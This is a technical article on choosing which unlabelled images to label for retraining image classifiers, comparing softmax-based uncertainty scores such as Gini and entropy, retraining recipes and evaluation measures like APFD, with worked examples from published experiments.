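# Black-box selection of images for labelling and retraining classifiers, by uncertainty and by diversity

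## The problem of choosing which images to label

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or the kinds of road sign. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which developers train on images that people have already labelled with the right class. A trained classifier gets some new images wrong, and its developers can often improve it by labelling some of the new images and training it again with them included. The images usually cost next to nothing, but labelling them is expensive. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) notes that ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures, took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. *k-Volume* (Tron, Celisse and colleagues, 2026) points out that doctors have to go through medical scans one by one. Developers can rarely afford to label every image, so they have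 to choose which ones to label, and researchers have proposed dozens of rules for choosing.

Suppose developers have trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 60,000 labelled images. They have since collected 10,000 unlabelled images (the pool) and can pay for 200 labels (the label budget). These proportions are realistic. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used those test images as a pool with budgets from 50 to 200.

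The developers first run every image in the pool through the classifier and record its outputs. This takes some computing time but no human labour, and Feng and colleagues consider that time negligible compared with the effort of labelling. A selection method then picks 200 images, people label them, and the developers retrain the classifier, commonly on the 60,000 old images and the 200 new ones together. The retraining gain is the increase in accuracy after retraining, measured on the same evaluation images before and after. Random selection, which gives every image in the pool the same chance of being picked, is the baseline that other methods must beat to be worth using.

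The developers cannot search for the best 200 images directly. A pool of 10,000 contains roughly $10^{424}$ different sets of 200, but the larger obstacle is that they would have to label a set and retrain on it to learn its value, which would use up the budget. Tron and colleagues write the ideal set as the solution of an optimisation problem, then abandon that approach for this reason. Every practical method therefore relies on a stand-in, a quantity that can be computed before any images are labelled and that may correlate with the gain from retraining.

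### The softmax output

The most popular stand-ins come from the classifier's output. With $N$ classes, the last layer of the network produces $N$ raw numbers $v_1, \dots, v_N$, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{e^{v_1} + \dots + e^{v_N}}$$

Raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become predicted probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. Feng and colleagues compare two outputs in a two-class problem, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). The classifier clearly favours one class for the first image but neither for the second, so a mistake is more likely on the second. An uncertainty score is a single number per image that is high when no class clearly leads. Perhaps the simplest is one minus the largest probability.

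Softmax outputs can be poor estimates of probability. The formula does not guarantee that a classifier is right nine times in ten when its largest output is 0.9, and the ten outputs of a digit classifier add up to 1 even if the picture shows a letter. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) add in *DeepGD* that the outputs of an insufficiently trained classifier are an unreliable guide to which images it will misclassify.

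### What a black-box method may use

A black-box method uses only the classifier's outputs and the images it chooses from. It does not use the network's weights, training set, or activations (the values its neurons take for a given image). In the running example, the method has the 10,000 images and a table of ten probabilities for each, but not the 60,000 training images.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues explain the black-box restriction on practical grounds, since a company that uses a proprietary or third-party classifier often has access to neither its internals nor its training data. Feng and colleagues note that black-box methods also spare the tester from recording many intermediate values and keep sensitive information inside the network private. If a service returned only the predicted class, without probabilities, uncertainty scores would be unavailable too, though a method could still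 select images by their content.

The black-box restriction applies only to choosing the images. Retraining changes the weights and usually reuses the 60,000 old images, so whoever retrains the classifier needs both. The restriction therefore makes most sense when a customer or outside tester picks and labels the images and the supplier does the retraining. A team that has both the weights and the old images may still prefer black-box methods, but only because they are simple and fast or because they work better.

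Some black-box methods are borderline cases, such as *DeepGD*, by Aghababaeyan and colleagues. To measure how varied a set of images is, *DeepGD* passes each image through VGG-16, a network that other researchers trained on ImageNet. VGG-16 produces similar feature vectors for similar images. The method is black-box because VGG-16 is separate from the classifier being tested, so its vectors are the same for any classifier. Feature vectors from the classifier's own inner layers might well suit the task better, but using them requires access to the classifier's internals, so it would not be black-box. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) accordingly treats diversity measures and output-based methods as conceptually different, although both are black-box.

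Some other methods seem to require little access to the network but are still not black-box. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) ranks images by how much the prediction varies across checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. The ranking uses no training data, but a customer will seldom have the checkpoints. Dropout methods repeat the prediction many times with a random part of the neurons switched off, which requires control over the network's inner workings. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey of 90 papers by Hu, Guo and colleagues, describes a method whose inventors use "partially black box" for a setting with access to gradients, which measure how a small change in the input affects the output. Computing gradients directly requires the weights, so that setting is not black-box on the stricter definition.

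Researchers often use two white-box measures as baselines. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output rises above a threshold for at least one image in the test set. It was modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, and later variants divide each neuron's range of values into smaller intervals to cover. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) proposed surprise adequacy, which measures how much a new image's neuron activations differ from those of the training images. One version estimates how rare the new activations are among those of the training images. The other uses distances between activations, and divides the distance from the new image to the nearest training image of the predicted class by the distance from that training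 image to its nearest neighbour in any other class. Both measures need access to the activations, and surprise adequacy also needs the training set.

### Three aims for a chosen set

Which images to choose depends on what the 200 labels are for. Zhang and colleagues formally define three aims. Let $M$ be the classifier, $P$ the pool, $S$ the chosen set and $\mathrm{acc}$ accuracy. The first aim is to find mispredictions, for which the best $S$ makes $\mathrm{acc}(M, S)$ as low as possible. The second is to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the whole pool, for which the best $S$ brings $\mathrm{acc}(M, S)$ as close as possible to $\mathrm{acc}(M, P)$. The third is retraining, for which the best $S$ makes $\mathrm{acc}(M_S, P \setminus S)$ as high as possible, where $M_S$ is the classifier after retraining with $S$ and $P \setminus S$ is the rest of the pool. Hu and colleagues add a fourth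 aim, choosing the best of several classifiers, but found only three papers that specifically pursue it.

If the classifier is right on 97 percent of the pool, it mispredicts 300 of the 10,000 images, and no set of 200 can be perfect both for finding mistakes and for estimating accuracy. A perfect set for finding mistakes consists of 200 of those 300, so the classifier's accuracy on it is zero. A perfect set for estimating accuracy has six mispredictions and 194 correct predictions, which is also what random selection yields on average.

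The perfect set for retraining is harder to picture, because its definition depends on a retrained classifier that does not exist until the images have been labelled. Mispredicted images are an obvious place to look. According to Zhang and colleagues, the intuition behind *DeepGini* is that uncertain images tend to reveal the classifier's faults, so retraining on them should improve it. This argument assumes that the existing classifier often mispredicts uncertain images, which anyone with labels can check by counting. It also assumes that mispredicted images are the most useful ones to train on, which could be false even if the first assumption is true.

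Choosing mispredicted images to label could fail in at least two ways. First, many mispredictions may have the same cause, which researchers call a fault. If the classifier mistakes every 7 with a crossbar for a 2, labelling 200 such sevens would address only that fault. Second, a mispredicted image may be unlike the others in the pool. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2009) gives the example of an image that lies exactly on the border between two classes but resembles nothing else in the pool, so its label would probably do little for overall accuracy. An image can also be useful without being mispredicted. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) argue that when the purpose is to improve the classifier, the question is whether the training set represented images of that kind well enough, rather than whether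 the classifier fails on the image.

### Test selection and active learning

Two groups of researchers arrived at much the same scores by different roads, and their vocabularies still differ.

The software-testing approach began with ordinary programs, whose collections of tests can grow until running them all takes too long. Engineers responded by first running the tests most likely to fail. Ordering the tests is called test prioritisation, and taking a limited subset is called test selection. The two differ little when a score ranks images one at a time, since the selection is just the top 200 of the ordering. With classifiers, running a test is cheap, and the main expense is finding the right answer, which testers call the oracle. Feng and colleagues argue that an ordering is useful here because the labellers can stop at any point and will already have dealt with the most suspicious images.

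Anyone searching this literature should expect inconsistent terminology. Hu and colleagues found 14 terms in 46 papers for the task of picking out wrongly predicted inputs, including "error detection", "bug detection" and "test selection". They also observe that software engineers treat the search for mispredictions as debugging and retraining as patching. That explains the usual set-up, in which the classifier is already trained and the method selects images only once. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019), an early example, ranks images by softmax output, dropout and surprise adequacy, then presents retraining on the top-ranked share as the natural next step.

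Active learning is the older approach and comes from machine learning. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale used the name uncertainty sampling for a loop in which people label some examples and train a classifier on them, and the classifier then picks new examples whose class is unclear. By 2009, Settles listed entropy, a standard measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, and low confidence in the top class as established ways to pick them. Active learning typically starts with few labels and a large unlabelled pool. In its current form, people label a small starting batch, train the classifier, choose another batch to label, and repeat until the total budget runs out. Tron and colleagues, who describe this procedure, sort the selection rules into three main families, which favour images that represent the pool, images unlike those already labelled,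 or images on which the classifier is uncertain. Random selection belongs to the first family.

With a budget of 200 labels, an active learner might label 50 random images, train on those, and then choose three more batches of 50, retraining after each. Each batch changes the classifier and therefore the scores of the remaining images. If the first batch teaches the classifier to recognise sevens with crossbars, the next can cover other kinds of image. A method that selects all 200 images at once has to rely on the original classifier's outputs for every choice. Choosing one image at a time would update the scores more often, but Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Active Learning* that a single image hardly changes a deep network.

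Guo and colleagues describe selecting test images for retraining as active learning with a single round, which takes place after training has finished and uses new data. Scores developed for test selection can therefore be used for active learning, and vice versa. Weiss and Tonella describe a setting that involves both, a deployed system whose users supply a constant stream of unlabelled images, some of which should become tests and some training data for the next version. These images may differ systematically from the training set, which is known as distribution shift. Academic research on active learning has often been further from practice. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020), an industrial study of autonomous driving, describes the earlier work as mostly laboratory experiments or work on public datasets.

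Evidence is harder to transfer between the traditions than scores are. Active learning researchers normally train the classifier themselves and have full access to it, so some of their methods use gradients or inner features that a black-box method cannot access. The amount of existing training data also differs. In active learning, 200 labelled images can be the classifier's entire training set, and choosing them well may matter a great deal. When the same 200 are added to 60,000 others, they make up about a third of one percent of the training data.

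## Retraining on the chosen images and measuring the gain

After people label the 200 chosen images, the developers have to decide which images to train on and which weights to start from. Researchers have made these choices differently, which can change the classifier's accuracy on some kinds of image by tens of percentage points. They also measure success in several ways, some of which involve no retraining.

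### Old images, new images or both

In new-only retraining, the developers train the classifier further on only the 200 new images. In combined retraining, they add the 200 to the original 60,000 and train on everything. New-only retraining is much quicker because, over five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images), the network processes 1,000 images instead of 301,000. But it can make the network forget what it learned from the original 60,000, because training adjusts the weights to reduce errors only on the images it includes. Combined retraining protects against this, but the old images outnumber the new ones 300 to 1, so the new ones have less influence on the weights.

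The developers can start retraining from the existing weights or from random ones. Starting from random weights only makes sense with combined retraining, because 200 images cannot replace 60,000. In their survey, Hu and colleagues define retraining as fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network for a few more epochs. Feng and colleagues instead added the chosen images to the training set and trained a new network. Of the 21 retraining studies that the survey lists, 14 used all the old training images along with the new ones, one used part of them, and six used the new images alone.

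The best evidence on image classifiers comes from an earlier experiment by the group behind that survey. *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared the two recipes on six image classifiers and four text classifiers. The image classifiers were two each for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For these, the researchers set aside a pool of 10,000 labelled images and mixed in altered images in proportions from 0 to 100 percent. They altered images by rotating, shifting or brightening them, for instance, or by adversarial attacks, which change the pixels slightly to fool the network. They then used six selection methods, including random selection, to choose 1, 3, 5 or 10 percent of the pool. Retraining always continued from the old weights, for five epochs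 on the smaller networks and ten on the CIFAR-10 networks, where five had not always been enough.

The researchers tested each retrained classifier on two sets of images held out from training, one of ordinary images and one with the same mixture as the pool. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the ten classifiers and six selection methods for a budget of 10 percent of the pool.

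| Altered share of the pool | New-only, ordinary test set | Combined, ordinary test set | New-only, test set like the pool | Combined, test set like the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −27.4 | 0.0 | +29.7 | +25.9 |
| 80% | −14.8 | +0.2 | +19.6 | +19.1 |
| 50% | −8.1 | +0.4 | +7.9 | +10.9 |
| 20% | −3.3 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +4.0 |

New-only retraining beats combined retraining on images like the pool only if nearly the whole pool is altered, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. For LeNet-5, an MNIST classifier, new-only retraining on a fully altered pool cut accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.9 to about 63 percent. Combined retraining left that accuracy unchanged and raised accuracy on the altered digits by 49 points, compared with 44 for new-only retraining. However, when the whole pool was altered, one of the CIFAR-10 classifiers gained 23 points on altered images from new-only retraining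 and 14 from combined retraining.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two tasks other than image classification, predicting a steering angle from a picture of the road and labelling Android apps as malware or harmless. On the steering data, combined retraining gained about 3.7 points on average and new-only retraining about 1.7. On the malware data, new-only retraining did better in 25 of 28 comparisons, by about one point on average.

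The steering average depends heavily on one of the eight settings, in which adversarial images made up half the pool. Combined retraining gained 27 to 29 points there, against 7 to 8 for new-only retraining. Without that setting, new-only retraining has the higher average gain, at about 0.8 points against 0.3 for combined retraining. Combined retraining still wins four of the remaining seven settings, but by less than half a point each time, and in two others it lowers accuracy where new-only retraining raises it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the malware result to the form of the data. They describe each app by 10,000 yes-or-no features, about 99 percent of them zero, and suggest that training on the new apps alone lets the network concentrate on the few features that matter. They did not test this explanation. For MNIST they adopted combined retraining based on the 2022 experiment.

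Combined retraining is therefore the safer default for image classifiers, though it needs the old training set. New-only retraining may be the only option for someone who has the weights but not the old images, and it may be acceptable if the classifier will never again see images of the old kind. Both comparisons varied only the data, so they don't show whether it is better to start from the old weights or from scratch.

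### Measuring how many mistakes a method finds

The average percentage of faults detected, or APFD, comes from ordinary software testing and scores a whole ordering of the pool. The "faults" in its name are single mispredictions here, not causes that several mispredictions share. Let $n$ be the number of images, $k$ the number that the classifier mispredicts, and $o_i$ the position of the $i$-th misprediction in the ordering. Then

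$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1 - \frac{o_1 + \dots + o_k}{kn} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

Suppose a pool has 10 images and a method ranks the two mispredicted ones 1st and 3rd. The positions add up to 4, so the APFD is $1 - 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85$. APFD is the area under the curve of the share of mispredictions found against the share of images labelled, as a labeller works down the list.

APFD cannot reach 1 if there are any mispredictions. In this example, the best ordering puts the two mispredictions first and scores 0.90, while the worst puts them last and scores 0.10. In general, the limits are $1 - k/2n$ and $k/2n$. Feng and colleagues therefore rescale the score so that the best ordering gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This changes 0.85 to about 0.94. A random ordering averages 0.5 on both scales.

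The fault detection rate is a simpler measure, the share of the chosen images that the classifier mispredicts. In the example, a budget of three labels gives a rate of two thirds. However, the highest possible rate depends on the pool. The LeNet-5 classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested on MNIST was right on 98.68 percent of 10,000 images and mispredicted 132, so even a perfect choice of 200 images would have a detection rate of only 66 percent. Some researchers solve this by dividing the number of mispredictions found by the budget or by the total number of mispredictions, whichever is smaller, so that a perfect choice always scores 1.

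In the survey, Hu and colleagues advise against the plain detection rate for another reason. If the pool has more mispredictions than the budget, several methods may select only mispredictions and all score 1. They recommend APFD or the receiver operating characteristic, a standard way of measuring how well a score separates two groups. APFD separates methods better, but part of what it measures is irrelevant when the budget is fixed. With a budget of two labels in the ten-image pool, a method that ranks the mispredictions 1st and 3rd finds one of them, and so does a method that ranks them 2nd and 10th, yet their APFDs are 0.85 and 0.45.

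### Measuring the improvement

To judge whether a retraining gain of, say, half a percentage point is large, it helps to know how much the classifier would have gained from labelling and retraining on the entire pool.

In their 2022 experiment, Hu and colleagues also retrained each image classifier on all 10,000 pool images. For LeNet-5 and a fully altered pool, combined retraining gained 61.3 points when they labelled every image and an average of 49.3 points across the six selection methods when they labelled a tenth. Labelling a tenth of the images thus produced about four fifths of the gain from labelling all of them.

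The share of the possible gain is informative only if that gain is large. Labelling all 10,000 images in a pool of ordinary digits improved the same classifier by about a tenth of a percentage point, or about ten test images. Any share of such a small gain is mostly noise, and it can even be negative. One CIFAR-10 classifier gained about 0.3 points from the whole ordinary pool but lost a little when retrained on a tenth of it.

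### Why finding more mistakes need not help

APFD and the fault detection rate describe the classifier before retraining and can be computed from the labels without any training, so they don't measure whether the network learned something from the chosen images. They can rise without a matching gain from retraining, most simply when a method finds the same mistake many times. For example, 200 misclassified sevens with crossbars give the same perfect detection rate as 200 mispredictions of many different kinds.

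Zhang and colleagues grouped mispredicted images by similarity and treated each group as one fault. For each of three MNIST groups, they retrained the classifier on 85 percent of the group's images. Accuracy rose by 67 points on average on the remaining 15 percent, and by 21 points on the other groups. Retraining on one group therefore corrected some mistakes in the others, but a labelling budget spent on a single group would leave most of those mistakes uncorrected.

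Retraining on mispredicted inputs can also lower accuracy. On Android apps from 2019, the distance-based version of surprise adequacy selected only mispredicted apps at every budget, a perfect detection rate. Retraining on them lowered accuracy by almost 28 points, while random selection, which found about five mispredictions per selection, raised it by 0.8. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the drop. Their comparison favoured retraining on only the new data for malware, and a network trained further on only its own mistakes could well unlearn much of what it had right. Although these data are not images, the case shows that detection rate is not a safe substitute for measuring the gain.

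### What a fair comparison needs

The comparison has to include random selection, since a method can beat another and still be no better than choosing images at random. Feng and colleagues, for instance, compared DeepGini's retraining gains only with those of methods based on neuron coverage.

A retrained classifier should be evaluated on images that were not used for retraining. According to the survey by Hu and colleagues, 48 percent of retraining studies evaluated it on the whole pool, including the chosen images. The true share may be slightly lower, because Hu and colleagues count *DeepGini* among these studies, whereas Feng and colleagues describe testing in that paper on a held-out half of their images.

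Evaluating on the whole pool favours methods that find mistakes. If a classifier is right on 97 percent of 10,000 images, and a method picks 200 of the mispredicted ones, memorising their labels raises accuracy on the pool by two points, even if the network does no better on any other image. Picking 200 images at random would find about six mispredictions, and memorising those adds 0.06 points. A milder form of the problem arises if the pool contains several altered copies of each picture. A random split puts copies of the same picture in both the retraining and test sets, so the classifier is tested on near-duplicates of images it trained on.

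Researchers should set aside evaluation images from the same source as the pool before any method selects images for labelling. The 2022 experiment shows why they should also test on a second set of ordinary images. A classifier that gains 44 points on altered digits but loses 36 on ordinary ones looks like a success if researchers test only the altered digits.

Researchers also need to repeat the training, because it produces a different network each time. The order of the training images is usually random, and random starting weights add further variation. In 2022 Hu and colleagues repeated every experiment five times, for a total of 71,280 retrained models. Zhang and colleagues ran methods with a random element three times and averaged the results, but ran deterministic methods such as the Gini score only once. A deterministic method always selects the same images, but one run can't average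 out the randomness of retraining on them. Gains on ordinary images are often a fraction of a point, so a single run leaves considerable doubt about which of two methods is better.

Finally, all methods should be compared with the same starting classifier, budget and retraining recipe. Comparisons between published gains often don't meet this condition. The 2022 paper notes that the original surprise adequacy experiments used only the new images for retraining, while the original DeepGini experiments used old and new images together, so the difference between their reported gains is partly due to the recipe. The number of epochs can also matter, as it did for CIFAR-10.

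### The bias from testing on the leftover pool

Zhang and colleagues measured the gain on the images left in the pool, so that memorised labels would not count. This introduces a bias in the opposite direction. Each method removes different images and is therefore tested on a different set. A method that is good at finding the classifier's mistakes removes them from its test set, which leaves less room for improvement.

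The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let the pool have $n$ images and $E$ mispredictions, and let a method choose $b$ images, $m$ of them mispredicted. The remaining $n - b$ images then contain $E - m$ mispredictions, and the gain cannot be larger than

$$\frac{E - m}{n - b}$$

because that is what correcting every remaining mistake would achieve. Zhang and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their published averages supply the numbers. They averaged over budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200, or 125 images on average. For LeNet-5, with 132 mispredictions in the pool, the Gini score found about 51 of them and random selection found one. The most that the Gini score could have gained is therefore $81/9875$, or about 0.82 points, and the most for random selection is $131/9875$, or about 1.33 points. The gains that Zhang and colleagues report are 0.45 and 0.96, so random selection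 appears to have done more than twice as well, but the two figures are not measured against the same ceiling.

They tested two weaker MNIST classifiers in the same way, and the same arithmetic applies. The ceilings are approximate because the arithmetic uses averages over the four budgets.

| Classifier (mispredictions in the pool) | Method | Mispredictions chosen | Highest possible gain | Reported gain | Share of the highest possible |
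|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (514) | Gini score | 69 | 4.51 | 3.41 | 76% |
| LeNet-1 (514) | Random | 7 | 5.14 | 3.94 | 77% |
| LeNet-4 (321) | Gini score | 62 | 2.62 | 2.04 | 78% |
| LeNet-4 (321) | Random | 5 | 3.21 | 2.60 | 81% |
| LeNet-5 (132) | Gini score | 51 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 55% |
| LeNet-5 (132) | Random | 1 | 1.33 | 0.96 | 72% |

Random selection gives a higher raw gain than the Gini score, by about half a point, for all three classifiers. When each gain is divided by the maximum possible gain, random selection's lead is almost zero for LeNet-1, small for LeNet-4 and still clear for LeNet-5. This division does not make the comparison fair, because selecting by Gini score removes the uncertain images. The remaining mistakes are mostly ones the classifier made with confidence, and these may be harder to correct than the mixture that random selection leaves.

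Including the chosen images in the evaluation changes the comparison again. On LeNet-5, the gain over the 9,875 images not chosen is 0.45 points for the Gini score, or about 44 corrected mistakes, and 0.96 points for random selection, or about 95. If each retrained network also classifies all its chosen images correctly, the Gini score corrects 51 more mistakes and random selection 1 more, for totals of about 95 and 96, which is practically a tie. But evaluating on the whole pool favours methods that find mistakes. The two retrained classifiers can look equal or far apart depending on which images are counted, and neither count measures their accuracy on new digits.

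The bias is smaller when the classifier makes many mistakes. In another of Zhang and colleagues' settings, half the MNIST pool was adversarial and LeNet-5 was wrong on about 4,990 images. Selection by Gini score picked 118 of these and random selection picked 61, so the ceilings on the gain were 49.4 and 50.0 points. That difference is negligible next to the 38 points that random selection gained. The bias matters most for accurate classifiers on ordinary images, where a few dozen mispredictions are a large share of the total.

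Setting aside evaluation images beforehand avoids both biases, and researchers who work with fully labelled collections can do this at no extra labelling cost. A team with an unlabelled pool has to buy those labels too, and may need more labels for evaluation than for retraining. On 1,000 evaluation images, a difference of half a percentage point in accuracy is only five images, which could easily be due to chance.

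## Scores computed from the predicted probabilities

The simplest black-box methods rank the pool by an uncertainty score and send the top images to the labellers. Four formulas are by far the most common in the literature, and several experiments have tested whether the choice of formula matters.

### The four formulas

Let $p_{(1)}$ be the largest predicted probability and $p_{(2)}$ the second largest. Conventions differ between papers, and some define the margin so that a low value means high uncertainty. All the scores below increase with uncertainty.

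| Score | Formula | Lowest and highest value with $N$ classes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | $1 - p_{(1)}$ | 0 and $1 - 1/N$ |
| Margin | $1 - (p_{(1)} - p_{(2)})$ | 0 and 1 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | 0 and $\ln N$ |
| Gini | $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$ | 0 and $1 - 1/N$ |

Maximum probability depends only on the top class and margin only on the top two, while entropy and Gini depend on every class. Weiss and Tonella call maximum probability "vanilla softmax" and margin "prediction-confidence score". The softmax ranking in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* uses entropy.

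The Gini score is the probability that two class names differ when they are drawn independently according to the predicted probabilities. Feng and colleagues explain this with a bag of shapes. Both draws give class $i$ with probability $p_i^2$, so the probability that they match is the sum of the squares, and the score is one minus that sum. For the output (0.9, 0.1), the draws match with probability $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$, so the score is 0.18. For (0.5, 0.5), the score is 0.5.

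The classifier always predicts the top class instead of drawing a class at random, so the Gini score is not its chance of being wrong. If the predicted probabilities were accurate, that chance would be exactly $1 - p_{(1)}$, so maximum probability would rank the images perfectly by their risk of misprediction and the Gini score could at best match it. Softmax outputs are often inaccurate, so this argument does not settle which score works better in practice, but it does mean that theory gives no reason to expect the Gini score to find more mistakes.

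Feng and colleagues justify their choice with a different property. They prove that the Gini score has a single maximum, which it reaches when all classes have the same probability. At a maximum, the method of Lagrange multipliers requires $-2p_i + \lambda = 0$ for every class $i$ with the same $\lambda$, so all the $p_i$ must be equal. They acknowledge that entropy has the same property and is almost equivalent, but prefer Gini because it is simpler and needs no logarithms. Weiss and Tonella point out that maximum probability has the property too, since the largest of $N$ probabilities cannot fall below $1/N$. Of the four scores, only margin lacks it, because with three or more classes it reaches its maximum whenever the top two classes tie, whatever the probabilities of the others.

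### Three images, four rankings

Suppose a classifier with three classes produces these outputs for three images.

| Image | Predicted probabilities | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.742 | 0.510 |
| B | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.040 | 0.625 |
| C | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.950 | 0.560 |

Maximum probability ranks A and B equally and C last. Margin ranks A first because its top two classes are almost level. Entropy and Gini rank B first, then C, then A, even though the classifier is more confident about C than about A. If the probabilities are accurate, the classifier would be wrong on A 50 percent of the time and on C 40 percent of the time, so a tester who can label only one of these two and wants to find a mistake should choose A. None of the formulas measures whether A or C would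 improve the classifier more after retraining.

Entropy and Gini can also rank two images differently. With four classes, the output (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has a Gini score of 0.50 and an entropy of 0.69, while (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a Gini score of 0.48 and an entropy of 0.94. Entropy gives small probabilities more weight, which could matter with a hundred classes, because the classifier often spreads a little probability over many of them.

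### When the rankings agree

With only two classes, the four scores always produce the same ranking. Let $m$ be the larger probability, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Maximum probability becomes $1 - m$, margin $2(1 - m)$, Gini $2m(1 - m)$ and entropy $-m \ln m - (1 - m)\ln(1 - m)$. All four fall as $m$ rises. This is clear for the first two, and the slopes of Gini and entropy, $2 - 4m$ and $\ln\frac{1-m}{m}$, are negative for $m > 0.5$. *RiskBlend* (2026) similarly notes that, with two classes, the Gini ranking is the ranking by distance from the decision boundary.

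With more classes the rankings can differ, but only where the classifier is quite unsure. Let $\varepsilon = 1 - p_{(1)}$. The remaining probabilities add up to $\varepsilon$, so their squares add up to at most $\varepsilon^2$ and at least $\varepsilon^2/(N-1)$. This gives

$$2\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon^2 \;\le\; \text{Gini} \;\le\; 2\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{N-1}$$

For a digit with a top probability of 0.95, the Gini score is between 0.095 and 0.097. Any digit with a top probability of 0.94 scores at least 0.113, so Gini and maximum probability always rank these two in the same order. A digit with a top probability of 0.50 can score anything from 0.50 to 0.72, and one with 0.60 anything from 0.48 to 0.62, so their order can flip. An accurate classifier gives most images a high top probability, so the two scores rank the whole pool almost identically. They disagree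 mostly near the top of the ranking, where a small labelling budget is spent, so only experiments can show whether the differences matter.

### The DeepGini experiments

Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini on eight classifiers, two each for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers cut from street photographs). They did not test the other three scores. They compared DeepGini with seven kinds of coverage, five based on neuron activations and two on surprise adequacy. For each kind, they used one or both of two methods, ranking images by how much each covers on its own or repeatedly picking the image that adds the most coverage to those already chosen.

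Choosing images by the neuron coverage they add and ranking them by their individual coverage both ran into problems. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, 22 of the 10,000 test digits were enough to reach the highest neuron coverage that the whole set could achieve at an activation threshold of 0.75. No remaining image could add coverage, so added coverage could not rank the rest. Another criterion counts the $k$ most active neurons in each layer as covered. Every image therefore covers exactly $k$ neurons per layer, so individual coverage cannot rank the images.

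DeepGini did far better than the coverage methods at finding mistakes. On the ordinary digits its rescaled APFD was 0.984, while the coverage methods ranged from 0.023 to 0.658 and several did worse than a random ordering. With adversarial images added to the pool, DeepGini reached 0.991 and no coverage method that finished scored above 0.503. DeepGini ranked the 10,000 digits in 0.45 seconds, while the slowest coverage method that finished took more than nine hours.

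Feng and colleagues used only adversarial images for retraining, reasoning that classifiers already above 90 percent accuracy would show little improvement on ordinary ones. They used four attacks to generate about 40,000 images for most of the classifiers, then put half in the pool and half in the evaluation set. They added the top 1, 2 and so on up to 10 percent of the pool to the original training set, training a new network each time.

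Accuracy on the evaluation half started at zero because the attacks had succeeded on every image. With 10 percent of the pool added, accuracy averaged 0.96 across the eight classifiers for DeepGini and between 0.83 and 0.85 for the coverage methods. The largest gap was for a VGG-16 network on SVHN, where DeepGini reached 0.97 and the best coverage method reached 0.80.

Finding more mistakes cannot explain this lead of more than ten points, because the classifier was wrong about every image in the pool and so every method selected only mispredictions. The methods differed in which mispredictions they picked, but Feng and colleagues do not analyse that difference. The lead is also hard to interpret because the retraining experiment had no random baseline, and coverage methods that order images worse than chance might well be worse than chance at retraining too.

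The absolute accuracies are probably too high as well, because the attacks turned 10,000 test images into about 40,000 adversarial ones, and an even split would normally put versions of the same image in both halves.

### Maximum probability against dropout and surprise

Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019), in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, studied the same problem with a wider set of methods, but of the four scores they included only maximum probability. They compared it with dropout-based measures, surprise adequacy and neuron coverage on eight classifiers for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. To measure how well each method finds mistakes, they computed the Kendall rank correlation between its score and whether the classifier was wrong. This correlation is high when mispredicted images usually score above correctly classified ones.

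On ordinary test images, maximum probability had correlations between 0.10 and 0.36. It was one of the two best methods, along with a dropout measure that counts how often the predicted class changes when random neurons are switched off. Correlations for the distance-based version of surprise adequacy ranged from 0.09 to 0.32, and those for neuron coverage were mostly close to zero. When Ma and colleagues added adversarial images, the correlations for maximum probability rose to between 0.64 and 0.78. They attribute the rise to the artificial noise in these images, which the classifier was not trained on and which makes it less confident.

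Part of the rise occurs because the highest possible correlation depends on the share of mispredicted images, though. If a share $e$ of the images is mispredicted and no two images have the same score, even a perfect ranking has a Kendall correlation of only about $\sqrt{2e(1-e)}$ in the usual version of the measure. The CIFAR-10 network VGG10 mispredicted 8 percent of the ordinary images, which gives a limit of about 0.38, and the correlation for maximum probability was 0.36. Adding an equal number of adversarial images raises the mispredicted share to slightly more than half and the limit to about 0.70, and the correlations for the same network were 0.70 to 0.71. This comparison is rough because ties between scores raise the limit. Still, the "moderate" correlations on ordinary images understate how well maximum probability ranked them.

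Ma and colleagues warn against relying on adversarial data. They computed correlations on adversarial images alone, including intermediate versions that the classifier still labelled correctly. For one attack that makes especially small changes, the correlations for maximum probability fell to between 0.44 and 0.66, and those for some dropout measures dropped sharply.

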